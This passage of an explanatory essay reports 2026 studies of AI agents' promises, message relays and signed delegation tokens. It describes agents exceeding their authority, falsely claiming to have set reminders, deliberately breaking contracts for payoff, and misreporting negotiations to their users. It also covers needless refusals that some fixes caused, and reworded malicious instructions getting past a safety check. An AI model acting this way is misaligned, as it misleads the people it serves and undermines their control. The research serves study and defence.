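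The legal question matters in practice because agents sometimes exceed their instructions. Liu tested 17 openly available models, which exceeded their authority in 2 to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model. They accepted terms that needed the principal's approval or shared a protected document without asking. When the principal tightened her limit midway, 13% of the agreements that followed met the old limit but not the new one. Liu did not test the leading commercial models, which may do better. With one model, a simple software check on binding steps removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements.

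If principals could escape every agreement that broke their private instructions, nobody could rely on an agent's word without seeing those instructions. Agency law already limits this for human representatives. A principal who has given others good reason to think that her representative may sign is usually bound when he does, even if she privately told him not to. The Restatement of Agency, the summary of US law from which Liu took the duties in the test, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as legal agents, which gives users even less room to blame the program. A legal rule can therefore make an agent credible by making its secret instructions irrelevant, whereas Schelling's representative is credible because the other side knows his instructions. The other side must still be able to tell whom the agent acts for, which signed authorisations can show.

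A right to sue is of little use when the stakes are small. Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he waited until 2024 for a sum that many people would not have pursued. No one will sue over a missed half-hour meeting, and an informal agreement to meet is usually not a contract. For such promises, a deposit that a neutral party holds in advance is more useful than a legal claim.

Deposits and lawsuits suit some promises badly, even when they work. The woman who missed her friend's concert could have her agent put down a large deposit that she loses if she misses the next one. Her friend could then be almost sure she would come. But a penalty large enough to bring an indifferent person makes her attendance poor evidence that she wanted to be there, and her friend may have hoped to find out whether she did.

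## Whether agents keep the promises they make for people

Most promises that agents make aren't backed by a deposit and would never reach a court. For example, the engineer's agent might write to the hydrologist, "If you can meet on Thursday, we'll send you the later rainfall data by Wednesday." Whether the hydrologist can count on getting the data depends on how reliably agents keep such promises, which several research groups measured in 2026.

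### What a promise consists of

Computer scientists call a promise of this kind a commitment. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, made the idea part of the design of systems with several agents. Building on that work, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, write a commitment as a list of six parts:

c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

In the computer scientists' definition of a commitment, a debtor owes a creditor an action once a condition holds, and must perform it within a set time unless the debt is released. In the example, the engineer owes the hydrologist the data by Wednesday once he agrees to meet, unless he releases her from the promise. The definition doesn't require that breaking the promise leave the debtor worse off, so a commitment in this sense can be cheap talk.

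*Commitments for MAS* distinguishes a social commitment, which one party owes to another (the creditor), from a psychological one, which is internal. If an engineer merely decides to publish her data, there is no creditor who can hold her to it or release her from it.

The lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2019) list cancelling and releasing as separate operations. The debtor can cancel a promise, and the creditor can release the debtor from it. If the engineer changes her mind after the hydrologist has agreed to meet, she cancels her promise and so breaks it. If he tells her that he no longer needs the data, he releases her, and the promise ends without being broken. In the slides, a debtor can also delegate the action while remaining ultimately responsible for it, as the engineer does when she leaves the sending to her agent.

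An agent can therefore fail to keep a promise in three ways. It may be unable to send the data, it may be able to send them but not do so, or it may drop the promise because someone other than the hydrologist told it to.

### Promises with nothing behind them

A chatbot that runs only when its user writes to it can't send her a reminder tomorrow, but it can still promise to. Tang and colleagues call such a promise an empty commitment. An outsider has to wait to see whether an ordinary promise is broken, but anyone who knows an agent's tools can recognise an empty commitment as soon as the agent makes it.

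The researchers collected 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder to pay the rent or a message when a software test finishes. They tried each request in five setups. In one, the agent had no tools. In another, it had basic tools, such as a calculator and a document search, which can't act after the conversation ends. The other three each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass tasks to human staff.

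The main test used four small open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about what they could do, 45.9% of their responses failed. They promised something impossible in 37.2% of responses and falsely reported having done something, such as setting a reminder, in another 8.7%. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B.

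These rates depend partly on the requests and on the automatic checker that labelled the responses. The researchers wrote about half of the requests, and those failed 52% of the time, compared with 26% for requests taken from real voice-assistant commands (averaged over two kinds of assistant). The checker also flagged some replies that human annotators accepted. Without the flagged replies that annotators would probably have accepted, the overall failure rate would still be at least 31.5%.

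OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4% of responses under the same conditions. It usually declined the request or explained how the user could arrange the reminder herself. It never falsely reported an action as done in its 5,860 responses across all the setups. The comparison is loose because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the responses, including its own, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

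Small models don't always use the right tool when they have it. With a scheduler available, the small models still scheduled nothing for 7.6% of the promises that required one, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Tang and colleagues tested three fixes on the small models. The first was a short paragraph of facts about what the agent could do after the conversation. The second was a set of rules requiring it to use the right tool at once or say plainly that it couldn't help. The third was a check on each finished reply, with the model rewriting any that failed. Each fix can make a model refuse requests that it could have carried out.

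| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 15% | 7% |
| Facts about the agent's abilities | 25% | 15% | 9% |
| Rules for using tools or declining | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Checking and rewriting replies | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Facts alone helped when the agent could do nothing, but not when it had a scheduler. Most of the remaining failures with a scheduler were promises to remember something or have somebody call, which a scheduler can't do. The rules more than doubled needless refusals. Checking and rewriting replies worked best, although it raised needless refusals by five percentage points when the agent had a memory. But rewriting a reply doesn't carry out the promised task. If the engineer's agent couldn't send files, a checker would keep the hydrologist from expecting the data, but he still wouldn't have it.

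### Promises that agents could have kept

An agent that can keep a promise may still profit more by breaking it. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* with a simulated catering business. A contract between a customer and a caterer sets out deliveries and payments over eleven weeks, during which ingredient prices can change and food can spoil. Nothing enforces the contract, so the customer can stop paying and the caterer can stop delivering.

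The researchers gave three frontier models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) 180 ready-made contracts. Each model played both customer and caterer, and in some games its opponent was a program that kept its side of the contract until the model broke its own. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90% of these games, depending on the model and the role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. As the customer, it typically withheld the last payment once the caterer had delivered everything. It complied in 83% of its turns, so a caterer who judged it by the first few weeks would have had little warning. Its average payoff was 366, compared with 344 for a customer program that kept its word.

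Models broke contracts about as often when a diligent party had a 95% chance of fulfilling them as when the chance was 55%, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. In a preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning, 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' appeared deliberate. One Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped to avoid the loss.

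The researchers had instructed the models only to maximise their payoff. When they added an instruction not to break the contract first, or told the models that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 3 and 13% of games, and the models earned less. How far a recipient can trust an agent's promise therefore depends heavily on the principal's instructions, which the recipient usually can't see. Secret instructions to a human representative create the same problem.

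Models can also agree to contracts they may be unable to keep. When they negotiated their own contracts, only 77% gave a diligent party at least a 95% chance of fulfilling the terms. The models rarely included clauses for a bad week, such as letting a caterer make up a missed delivery later, unless the researchers prompted them to.

An earlier generation of models showed the same weakness in simple games. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six games where players announce what they will do and then choose in private. In one game, three players have five tokens each. Whatever they put into a common pool grows by half, and they share it equally. If all three promise to give everything and do so, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one of them secretly gives nothing while the others keep their promise,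 that player ends up with 10 tokens and the other two with 5 each.

Across all the games, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. They did so 73% of the time when it would benefit the model without harming the group, and 38% of the time when it would harm the group. That difference might reflect some restraint, but the two kinds of opportunity arose mostly in different games. For most of the models, the written reasoning behind most broken promises contained little or no acknowledgement that the model was breaking one.

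These figures come from games that gave models little reason to keep a promise. Each game was played once, breaking an announcement carried no penalty, and the instructions asked for the best outcome for the model. The researchers also wrote the announcements for the models. Shi and colleagues think that models that break promises assigned to them would probably break their own too. But an agent that chooses its promises can avoid making ones it would later want to break. In the board game that Wyse and colleagues used to test contracts, agents did choose their own promises, and one model broke almost none of them while another broke nearly all. An average across models is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular agent will keep its promises.

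Agents sometimes break promises even when nobody benefits. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents discussed how to divide a limited stock of resources before each placed its order. If the two orders together exceeded the stock, both agents got nothing. An AI judge found that agents abandoned an agreement they had just made in 17.1% of all rounds, and in 41.7% of rounds where the orders exceeded the stock. In some cases, the agent that had proposed the division worked out a new one from scratch, and its private notes didn't mention the agreement.

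In a follow-up with one pair of models, Yao and colleagues showed both agents everything about each other's projects. The share of rounds with an abandoned agreement fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%, so missing information was not the main cause of the breaches. The study's models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash) are no longer among the strongest, and the judge's labels agreed only moderately with human annotators'. Still, the right remedy depends on why an agent breaks its promise. A deposit gives an agent a reason to keep a promise it would otherwise break for gain, but it helps little if the agent loses track of the promise before it acts.

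### Who may call off a promise

An agent keeping track of a promise must also track whether anyone has ended it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, studied this in simulated workplace chats where a team shares one agent. In one chat, Alice asks the agent to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and it promises to do so. Before the agenda is ready, somebody tells the agent not to bother.

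Under Wei and colleagues' rule, only Alice (the creditor), anyone she has named to decide for her, and anyone the operator's written policy authorises can release the agent. Two simpler rules give different answers. If the highest-ranking person decides, Alice's manager can cancel the booking, but a junior colleague Alice put in charge can't. If the last person to speak decides, anyone can cancel it.

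The researchers combined fifteen situations with eight kinds of promise and varied the wording, the length of the wait and whether the agent had a written policy. This produced 1,440 episodes, three-quarters of which they used for the results. Under the one-paragraph policy, only the requester or someone she named could cancel a request, and the agent was supposed to check any other cancellation with her. When the agent had no policy, the researchers did not count obeying a manager's cancellation as an error, because workplaces can reasonably differ on whether to allow it.

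The three error rates in the table are for agents without a policy. The ledger is the agent's running record of each promise, who it is owed to and whether it still stands.

| Model | Acted after a valid release | Dropped a promise on the wrong person's word | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Correct overall: no policy / policy / policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 61% | 64% | 25% / 35% / 40% |
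| Qwen3.5 9B | 67% | 18% | 8% | 32% / 44% / 48% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% | 19% | 8% | 36% / 59% / 67% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4% | 64% | 31% | 35% / 63% / 73% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 58% | 36% | 29% / 49% / 83% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 28% | 17% | 50% / 81% / not tested |

Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma mostly failed by carrying out promises after they had been validly released from them. In 69% of cases where Alice cancelled her own request, Qwen3.5 9B acknowledged the cancellation and then booked the room anyway once the agenda was final. Llama instead dropped promises, but it did so about as often when nobody had tried to cancel them as when the wrong person had, so it was mostly forgetting them rather than obeying that person.

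The larger Qwen model and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely or never acted on a cancelled promise, but they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of cases, respectively, when one of Alice's peers, who had no right to cancel it, directly told them "don't book it." GPT-6.1 Sol's average is much lower because it usually asked Alice when a peer only hinted that she no longer needed the room. It also asked her in 89% of cases when a peer reported that she had cancelled, but never when her manager reported it. Greater capability therefore helped models keep track of whether a promise still stood, but not recognize who had the authority to change it.

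Agents made a similar error in reverse. When Alice cancelled and a peer then told the agent to go ahead, every model except GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed the peer in at least two-thirds of cases without a policy. GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed the peer in 8% of those cases.

The policy and the ledger corrected different errors. With a ledger but no policy, Qwen3.5 9B carried out released promises in 6% of cases, down from 67%. But the five models tested with a ledger recorded 42 to 85% of invalid cancellations as genuine releases, and then acted on those records. The policy specified which cancellations to record. All five models scored higher with both than with the policy alone, although the gain was statistically clear only for GPT-6 Luna, whose score rose from 49 to 83%.

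The contents of the record also matter. When the researchers supplied a note of whom each promise was owed to, but not whether it still stood, Gemma carried out released promises in 74% of cases, up from 53%. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a fuller record that follows each task agents delegate to each other from the first request to verified completion.

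### What a recipient can infer from "we will"

When an agent promises its own user a reminder, the user is both the principal and the creditor. She can look up which tools the agent has and change its instructions if it breaks the promise. The hydrologist can do neither with the engineer's agent, which also works for someone whose interests may differ from his. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes a tension between loyalty to the principal and helpfulness to the outsider, which doesn't arise when an agent talks only to its own user. GPT-6.1 Sol's low rate of empty promises to users is therefore weak evidence about whether a frontier agent will keep its promises to the hydrologist, whose situation is closer to that of the catering contracts.

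The rule about releases also works differently for outsiders. If the engineer tells her agent on Tuesday not to send the data, the agent has good reason to obey, but she can't release herself from the promise to the hydrologist. The agent should at least tell him that the data aren't coming. Wei and colleagues did not test this conflict, since all the promises in their study were made to members of the team that the agent served.

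"We will" also leaves unclear who will act. The agent may mean that it will send a file itself, that the engineer has agreed to do something, or that she probably would agree if it asked. Tang and colleagues point out that one agent can't commit another just by promising that it will act. Yet agents that speak for an organisation often make such promises. When the small models without tools played a customer-service agent for an energy company, 27% of their promises were that a colleague or the team would act, compared with 1% when they played a general assistant. When models had a tool for passing tasks to human staff, none of these promises were empty.

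An agent's authority is often unclear, even to the agent. Ordinary software gives each user precise permissions, but agents get their authority from instructions in everyday language, which *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) describes as inherently ambiguous. The law may or may not hold the engineer to what her agent wrote, but that wouldn't show the hydrologist whether the engineer knows about the promise.

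People may not know what their agent has agreed to for them, or may have the wrong idea of it. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between agents, some of which could consult a simulated user. Agents with a user misreported the negotiation to that user, or left out an important alternative, in 13% of games. The rate varied greatly by model and was 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra but 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

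Promises that agents had no authority to make were rarer in these negotiations. Agents with a user offered or accepted terms that were not open to negotiation in about 1% of games. In one case, an agent offered to lower an hourly rate in exchange for guaranteed follow-on work, which was not open to negotiation. More often, agents exaggerated how firm their users were. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17% of games when a user took part, compared with 3% when the agents had only written instructions. One user described a target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Recipients should therefore be as cautious about an agent's claims of what its user can't accept as they are about its promises of what the user will do.

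Suppose the engineer's agent has checked with her 80% of the time when it writes "we'll be there on Thursday". She keeps 90% of the appointments she knows about and none of the others, so the chance that she comes is 72%. The hydrologist can ask the agent whether she has agreed to the meeting herself. If the agent always answers truthfully, a yes raises the chance to 90%. If it also says yes in a quarter of the cases where it hasn't checked, a yes raises the chance only to about 85%.

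He can avoid part of this uncertainty by relying on fewer promises. An agent that can send the rainfall data on Wednesday can usually send them today, so he can ask for the file before he agrees to meet. He then has to rely on a promise only for the meeting itself.

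## What a message loses when agents relay it

Suppose the engineer tells her agent, "I can probably make Thursday. I'm worried about the flood wall, and the council votes on the 14th." Her agent writes to the hydrologist's agent, which passes the request to a scheduling agent, and the hydrologist reads, "Meeting on Thursday about a flood wall." The agents have dropped the "probably", the worry and the date of the vote, so these signals can't help him, even though they were honest.

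### A hundred relays

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a version of the game of telephone to test what survives when agents relay a text. They gave the text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". A fresh copy of the model then received only the resulting message and the same instruction. Each chain had 100 relays, and the researchers ran each chain 100 times. At the end, the model rewrote the last message for a human reader.

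One text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. The researchers had marked 26 elements in it, including names, dates, figures, quotations and hedges. On average, 8.8 of them survived, and about two-thirds had disappeared within the first 20 relays. The messages shrank to about 50 words, and the rewrite for a human reader restored almost nothing.

Hedges were among the first things to disappear. Half were missing after a single relay, as were half of the claims, such as a councilman's view that the timetable was unrealistic. It took one to three relays for half of the percentages, quotations and durations to disappear, and 7 to 57 for half of the dates, vote counts and people's names. The name of the city survived in every chain. In the engineer's message, the word "Thursday" would probably survive more relays than the hedge "probably".

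Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that tentative claims arrive looking more certain than they were. The news article supports this only weakly, because it contained just two marked hedges, and a hedge may often have disappeared along with the claim it qualified. Their second experiment tests the idea directly, using ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a 0-to-10 certainty scale, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2, and all ended close to 4.4. Tentative texts gained up to 1.8 points, while assertive ones lost up to 2.6.

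The relays made claims of differing certainty sound more alike, an effect close to pooling, rather than simply making everything sound more certain. If promises behave like claims about sweeteners, "she might come" and "she will definitely come" would end up sounding almost the same.

### What happens to feelings

Relaying also weakened strong emotion. The researchers wrote five versions of a post announcing a new job in Seattle, from flat to overwhelmed, and had another language model rate their emotional intensity from 1 to 7. The most intense post's score fell from 6.75 to 3.65. The next post's score fell from 5.05 to 1.50, below that of a much calmer post, which went from 3.16 to 1.83, so a reader comparing the relayed versions would have misjudged which of those two senders seemed to care more.

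When agents relayed five such posts together in one text, the gap between the most and least intense passages shrank from 4.5 points to 1.3. A digest of the hydrologist's inbox would similarly combine several messages, and he needs the differences between senders to decide whom to answer first.

Some emotions survived better than others. The table shows how often a post still expressed mainly its original emotion.

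| Original emotion | After 10 relays | After 100 relays | After the rewrite for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

The last column matters even for short chains, because a message meant for a person usually ends with a rewrite for a human reader. Anxiety persisted through 100 relays between agents, but a single rewrite of this kind then turned more than half of the anxious posts into hopeful ones. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that the model equates being helpful to people with being positive. They tested this step only at the end of long chains, so its effect on a new message could differ. They also did not measure urgency, and anxiety is the closest proxy for it.

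About 200 people per type of text then read either the originals or the relayed versions. Readers of the library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly with the original and 42% with the relayed version. Yet readers found the relayed sweetener texts more credible, whether the original was tentative (4.42 out of 7, compared with 3.78) or assertive (4.31, compared with 3.42). Personal posts seemed less genuine after relaying, and the rating for the most intense one fell from 6.02 to 4.74. On this evidence, the hydrologist would trust the engineer's "Thursday" more than the engineer intended and would find her worry less genuine.

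### Shorter chains and stricter instructions

Much of the loss happened early in the chain, which matters because few real messages pass through 100 agents, and the engineer's passes through three. Half the hedges were gone after one relay, hope and disgust had mostly disappeared by the tenth, and overall emotional intensity fell fastest in the first ten. A short chain is therefore much more likely to preserve names and dates than expressions of doubt.

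*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) found that a capable model lost almost none of a message's facts over six relays. Each message was a brief with twelve facts about a task such as a software migration, including who was responsible, the deadline and what was forbidden. Every agent had to pass on the complete brief in one of five formats, from free prose to strictly labelled fields. A strong DeepSeek model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. Requiring it to also analyse the brief at each step changed the result by less than two percentage points.

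A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept only 61 to 82% of the facts, depending on the format. It did best with ordinary prose and an instruction to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, keeping 96% of the facts after the first relay and 82% after the sixth. With a form of six fixed fields, it lost 20% in the first relay, when it had to sort the prose into the fields, but less than five percentage points more over the next five. Zeng suggests that a fixed field gives each fact a stable place. The strong model didn't need the form, because with the instruction to copy exactly it kept every fact in messages about a quarter shorter.

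The two studies' results probably differ mainly because of their instructions. Gemini had to choose the important parts, while Zeng's agents had to repeat everything. The studies also used different models and texts, so the comparison can't prove this. Zeng tested only facts, and an agent could pass on every fact in the engineer's message, including the date of the council's vote, and still leave out that she is worried.

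Agents that relay a message faithfully also relay its mistakes and lies. In some of the small model's chains, Zeng replaced the name of the person responsible with a wrong one after the third relay. The wrong name was still there after the sixth relay in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the format.

Another remedy is to send the original along with the summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had chains of eight agents learn the hidden rules of small games, each leaving a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Normally, an agent wrote its note from the previous note and its own game. When agents could also consult the full record of earlier games, the stronger models recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the games where the chain had lost the most. The notes were no longer than before, but agents could now draw on the original records as well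 as the previous summary. Telling agents to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little.

Working out the rules of a game is a different task from passing on a request. Still, the engineer's agent could easily attach her original two sentences, so that the hydrologist's agent summarises her words rather than another agent's interpretation of them.

### How losses add up

If every relay keeps a share g of a signal, the amount left after L relays is

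remaining signal = g^L × original signal

With g = 0.9, 81% remains after two relays and 59% after five. The library article lost roughly half its hedges in the first relay, which corresponds to g = 0.5. At that rate, only 25% remains after two relays.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) derives this formula for a yes-or-no message, such as whether a request is urgent. It measures how far the message beats guessing by defining the signal as 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the message is right. A relay that reverses the answer 5% of the time keeps 90% of the signal, so five such relays keep 59%. If the first agent is always right, the hydrologist then gets the right answer about 80% of the time, compared with 50% if he guessed.

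In the model, all relays are equally reliable, their errors are independent and no new evidence enters along the way. In practice, an agent that checks with the engineer or reads her original message can restore what earlier relays lost. Copies of the same AI model may also share habits. If they all drop the word "probably", all of that loss happens at the first relay.

The formula fits the library article badly. Falling from 26 elements to 8.8 over 100 relays corresponds to an average g of about 0.989, which would leave about 21 elements after 20 relays, but only about 9 were left. The average combines hedges, which vanished almost immediately, with the city's name, which survived every relay. Loss can level off even within a single kind of signal, as it did for hope between the tenth relay and the hundredth. A value of g estimated from a long chain therefore underestimates the loss in the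 first few relays.

The formula does better when each relay risks losing the whole message. Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, simulated agents whose inboxes were full of unwanted mail. Half of the agents read messages with a refundable deposit first, while the other half read in order of arrival and never reached the genuine requests. In a network of 1,005 agents, requests sent directly found 42% as many suitable partners as they did when all agents read messages with deposits first. Requests that agents had to forward, over an average of 3.7 steps, found only 5% as many.

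If each step keeps 42%, the formula predicts 4%. The same calculation gives 13% for a network of 250 agents, where the actual figure was 10%, and 11% for a network of 50, where the actual figure was 26%. The predictions are rough, partly because each request travelled along several paths at once.

### A separate field for priority

Labelled fields survive copying, so the obvious fix is to record doubt and urgency in separate fields, such as "attendance: tentative" or "priority: urgent". LAAC, the system that interviews senders, already turns their answers into a structured record.

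Doubt is hard to record in a data field. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that agents pass on decisions without the doubt behind them, and that a neatly filled field then looks as if someone had checked it. Suppose the engineer's agent finds Thursday only slightly better than Friday and enters "Thursday". The hydrologist's agent can't tell this from a firm choice. Adding a confidence score of 55% would help, and in the researchers' tests a signal of uncertainty made every model less overconfident about what it had received. But a score alone doesn't convey the alternatives, as *LProp* (2026) points out, so the hydrologist's agent still wouldn't know to offer Friday. Writing "Thursday, or Friday if necessary" would solve the problem.

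Urgency is easy to record in a field, but it is also easy to set the field to "urgent" when the message isn't. People already exaggerate urgency without agents. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes how people who report problems to a public platform may do this to get priority.

Suppose 10 of the hydrologist's 60 requests are urgent. If only those carry the label, he can rely on it. If half of the other 50 senders use it too, 35 requests carry the label and only 29% of them are urgent. If everyone uses it, the figure is 17%, the same as if the field didn't exist. A sender who honestly enters "routine" goes to the back of the queue, so she has a reason to exaggerate. The field has become cheap talk again, though it can still work between colleagues who want much the same thing.

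The word "urgent" may also influence the agents that read it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents closed more deals when every turn included a reminder to act with urgency than when it included a countdown of the time left. This suggests that an agent may react more strongly to the word "urgent" than to the deadline that justifies it. However, the reminder came from the researchers, so the result doesn't show that agents would believe a stranger who labels a message urgent.

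A priority field therefore needs a limit on its use. One option is to give each sender a few marks, as the economists' job market does, but someone with three emergencies in a month may have only two marks. A currency that people can spend only on priority is more flexible. In *Urgency-aware Optimal Routing in Repeated Games through Artificial Currencies*, Salazar, Paccagnan and Agazzi (2020) modelled commuters who pay for routes in such a currency, so taking the fast road on an ordinary day leaves less to spend on an urgent one. In their model, well-chosen prices reduced commuters' discomfort by 14 to 20% compared with a central plan that ignored urgency. But this requires people to use the same system repeatedly, and the engineer may write to the hydrologist only once.

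Charging real money can also discourage misreporting in single requests. *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (2026) models commuters who report when they want to travel. With a suitable toll, the gain from misreporting shrinks towards zero as the time slots become shorter, but some gain always remains without the toll.

The required deposit has to be high enough, however, to deter unwanted senders from matching it. When the inboxes in Sreedhar and colleagues' simulation were overloaded, reading messages with deposits first found about 60% of the agents a request needed, while reading in order of arrival found none. Unwanted senders who put up half the required deposit gained nothing. When they matched it, the result was the same as reading in order of arrival, and when they doubled it, the genuine requests went unread.

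A field for how firm a commitment is has the same weakness, and an agent may overstate the firmness without being asked. Pan and colleagues' agents often told the other side that a flexible preference was a fixed limit. Instead of "firm", the engineer's agent could state what she would lose by not coming, such as a deposit of 5 held by a booking service. For urgency, it could say that she has used one of her two marks for the month. Agents should relay such statements as reliably as other facts, and she can't truthfully make them to all sixty hydrologists unless she puts up sixty deposits or has sixty marks.

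But an agent could invent the deposit, and every agent after it would copy the false claim. The hydrologist's agent would have to confirm the deposit with the booking service, or the marks with whoever counts them. A digital signature could prove that no agent had altered the field on the way, but not that the message was urgent, because the engineer's agent can sign "urgent" on sixty messages as easily as on one.

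## What a chain of agents can prove about the person who started it

A signature can show that a particular person allowed an agent to act, but it can't show that a message is urgent. For example, a hotel might get a room request from an unfamiliar agent acting for another agent, which works for someone called Alice. The hotel would want to know whether Alice agreed to the request. In 2026, researchers and companies published several designs for a delegation token, a small signed file that travels with such a request.

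### What a delegation token contains

Someone signs a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which keeps the whole history of a task in one file. The file identifies the person who started the task and states in ordinary language what she authorised. It can also limit which tools the agents may use and how many times they may pass the task on. The file expires after 24 hours by default and is valid for only one session. Each agent that passes on the task adds an entry with its name, the time and a summary of what it is doing. The signature on each entry covers the original signature and all earlier entries, so changing an entry invalidates its signature and every later one. Someone could still cut entries off the end, because the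 remaining file is a valid record of an earlier stage.

A recipient checks the version, the expiry time, the original signature, the numbering and signatures of the entries, the number of steps and the session. The checks take less than two milliseconds for a chain of ten steps and don't require contacting a central service.

HDP records the person's limits but doesn't enforce them. The file also has only one set of limits, so if Alice's assistant lets another agent spend less than she allowed, the lower figure can appear only in a summary. In the protocol's first version, the issuer's key signs every entry, so an entry proves that the issuer recorded a step but doesn't prove that the named agent took it.

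Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, proposes a separate token for each step:

τ = (id, src, dst, σ, ι, π, h, t, sig)

Here src grants the authority and dst receives it, σ is the set of permitted actions, ι describes the purpose, π lists the rules that apply, t is the expiry time, and sig is the signature. Each token links to the previous one through h, the previous token's hash, which is a digital fingerprint like the one remote attestation uses to reveal altered software. The first token must come from a person, and whoever receives one token must grant the next.

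A central service signs all the tokens. It is ordinary software, not a language model, so nobody can talk it into an exception. Before signing, it checks that

σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ

which means that each token permits only actions that the previous one also permitted. This is attenuation, the rule that each step in a delegation chain may pass on no more authority than it received. Rules can only accumulate, so an organisation that joins the chain may add its own but can't drop earlier ones.

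### One booking, step by step

Suppose Alice lets her assistant spend $500 on a trip to Porto. The assistant lets a travel company's agent spend $200 of that on a room, and that agent asks a hotel to hold one. If they all trust the same signing service, the hotel receives two tokens and a request.

| | From | To | Content | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's token | Alice | Assistant | Buy transport, hold or book a room for 8 May, spend up to $500 | Friday |
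| Assistant's token | Assistant | Travel agent | Hold or book a room for 8 May, spend up to $200, with the hash of Alice's token | Thursday |
| Request | Travel agent | Hotel | Hold a $180 room for 8 May | Thursday |

The hotel checks that the service signed both tokens and that neither has expired. It hashes Alice's token and compares the result with the hash in the assistant's token. A match ties the $200 to this trip and not to some other permission she gave. The travel agent must also prove that it is the agent named in the assistant's token, for instance by signing the request with its own key.

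The hotel then compares the spending limits. The $180 room is within the travel agent's $200 limit, which is within Alice's $500 limit. Permission to hold a room must also appear in both tokens. If Alice had allowed only purchases, a hold would exceed her permission even though it costs nothing.

| Problem | What the hotel finds |
|---|---|
| The assistant's token is missing | Nothing connects the travel agent to Alice |
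| The assistant's token allows $800 | The limit is higher than Alice's |
| Someone changes $500 to $900 in Alice's token | The signature fails, and the hash no longer matches |
| The request arrives on Friday | The assistant's token has expired |
| The assistant gives three agents $200 each | Nothing wrong, though the total is $600 |
| Alice cancels the trip on Wednesday | Nothing wrong, unless the hotel asks the service again |

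A missing token doesn't prove fraud, since the assistant may have hired the travel agent. But the hotel has no evidence that it did, and should refuse or ask for the token.

The three agents with $200 each show a weakness in attenuation. Each token obeys the rule when compared with Alice's, but the rule doesn't limit their total. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on such totals among the main unsolved problems. Somebody has to keep a running total and set money aside before an agent can spend it. Even that wouldn't limit holds, because they don't use up any money. The assistant could place holds at five hotels, each with a valid chain, although Alice needs only one room.

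Cancellation is difficult because a hotel that checks tokens without contacting anyone can't learn that Alice has changed her mind. HDP has this limitation and relies on short expiry times. SentinelAgent requires agents to ask the service again before every high-risk action, and at regular intervals for medium-risk ones. Withdrawing an agent's permission doesn't release Alice from a promise the agent has already made to the hotel.

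Software can easily compare amounts and dates, but if Alice also asked for "somewhere quiet", that is harder to check. SentinelAgent uses a language model to check whether each new instruction contradicts the original purpose. An off-the-shelf model caught only 1.7% of malicious instructions, and further training on 190 examples raised this to 88.3%. But when attackers carefully reworded their instructions, 20 out of 23 got past the check. The complete system blocked all 150 attacks in Patil's own benchmark because it also restricts which software functions an agent can call and what kinds of output it can return. Those restrictions would stop the travel agent from buying a car, but not from booking a noisy room.

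### Signed permission to buy

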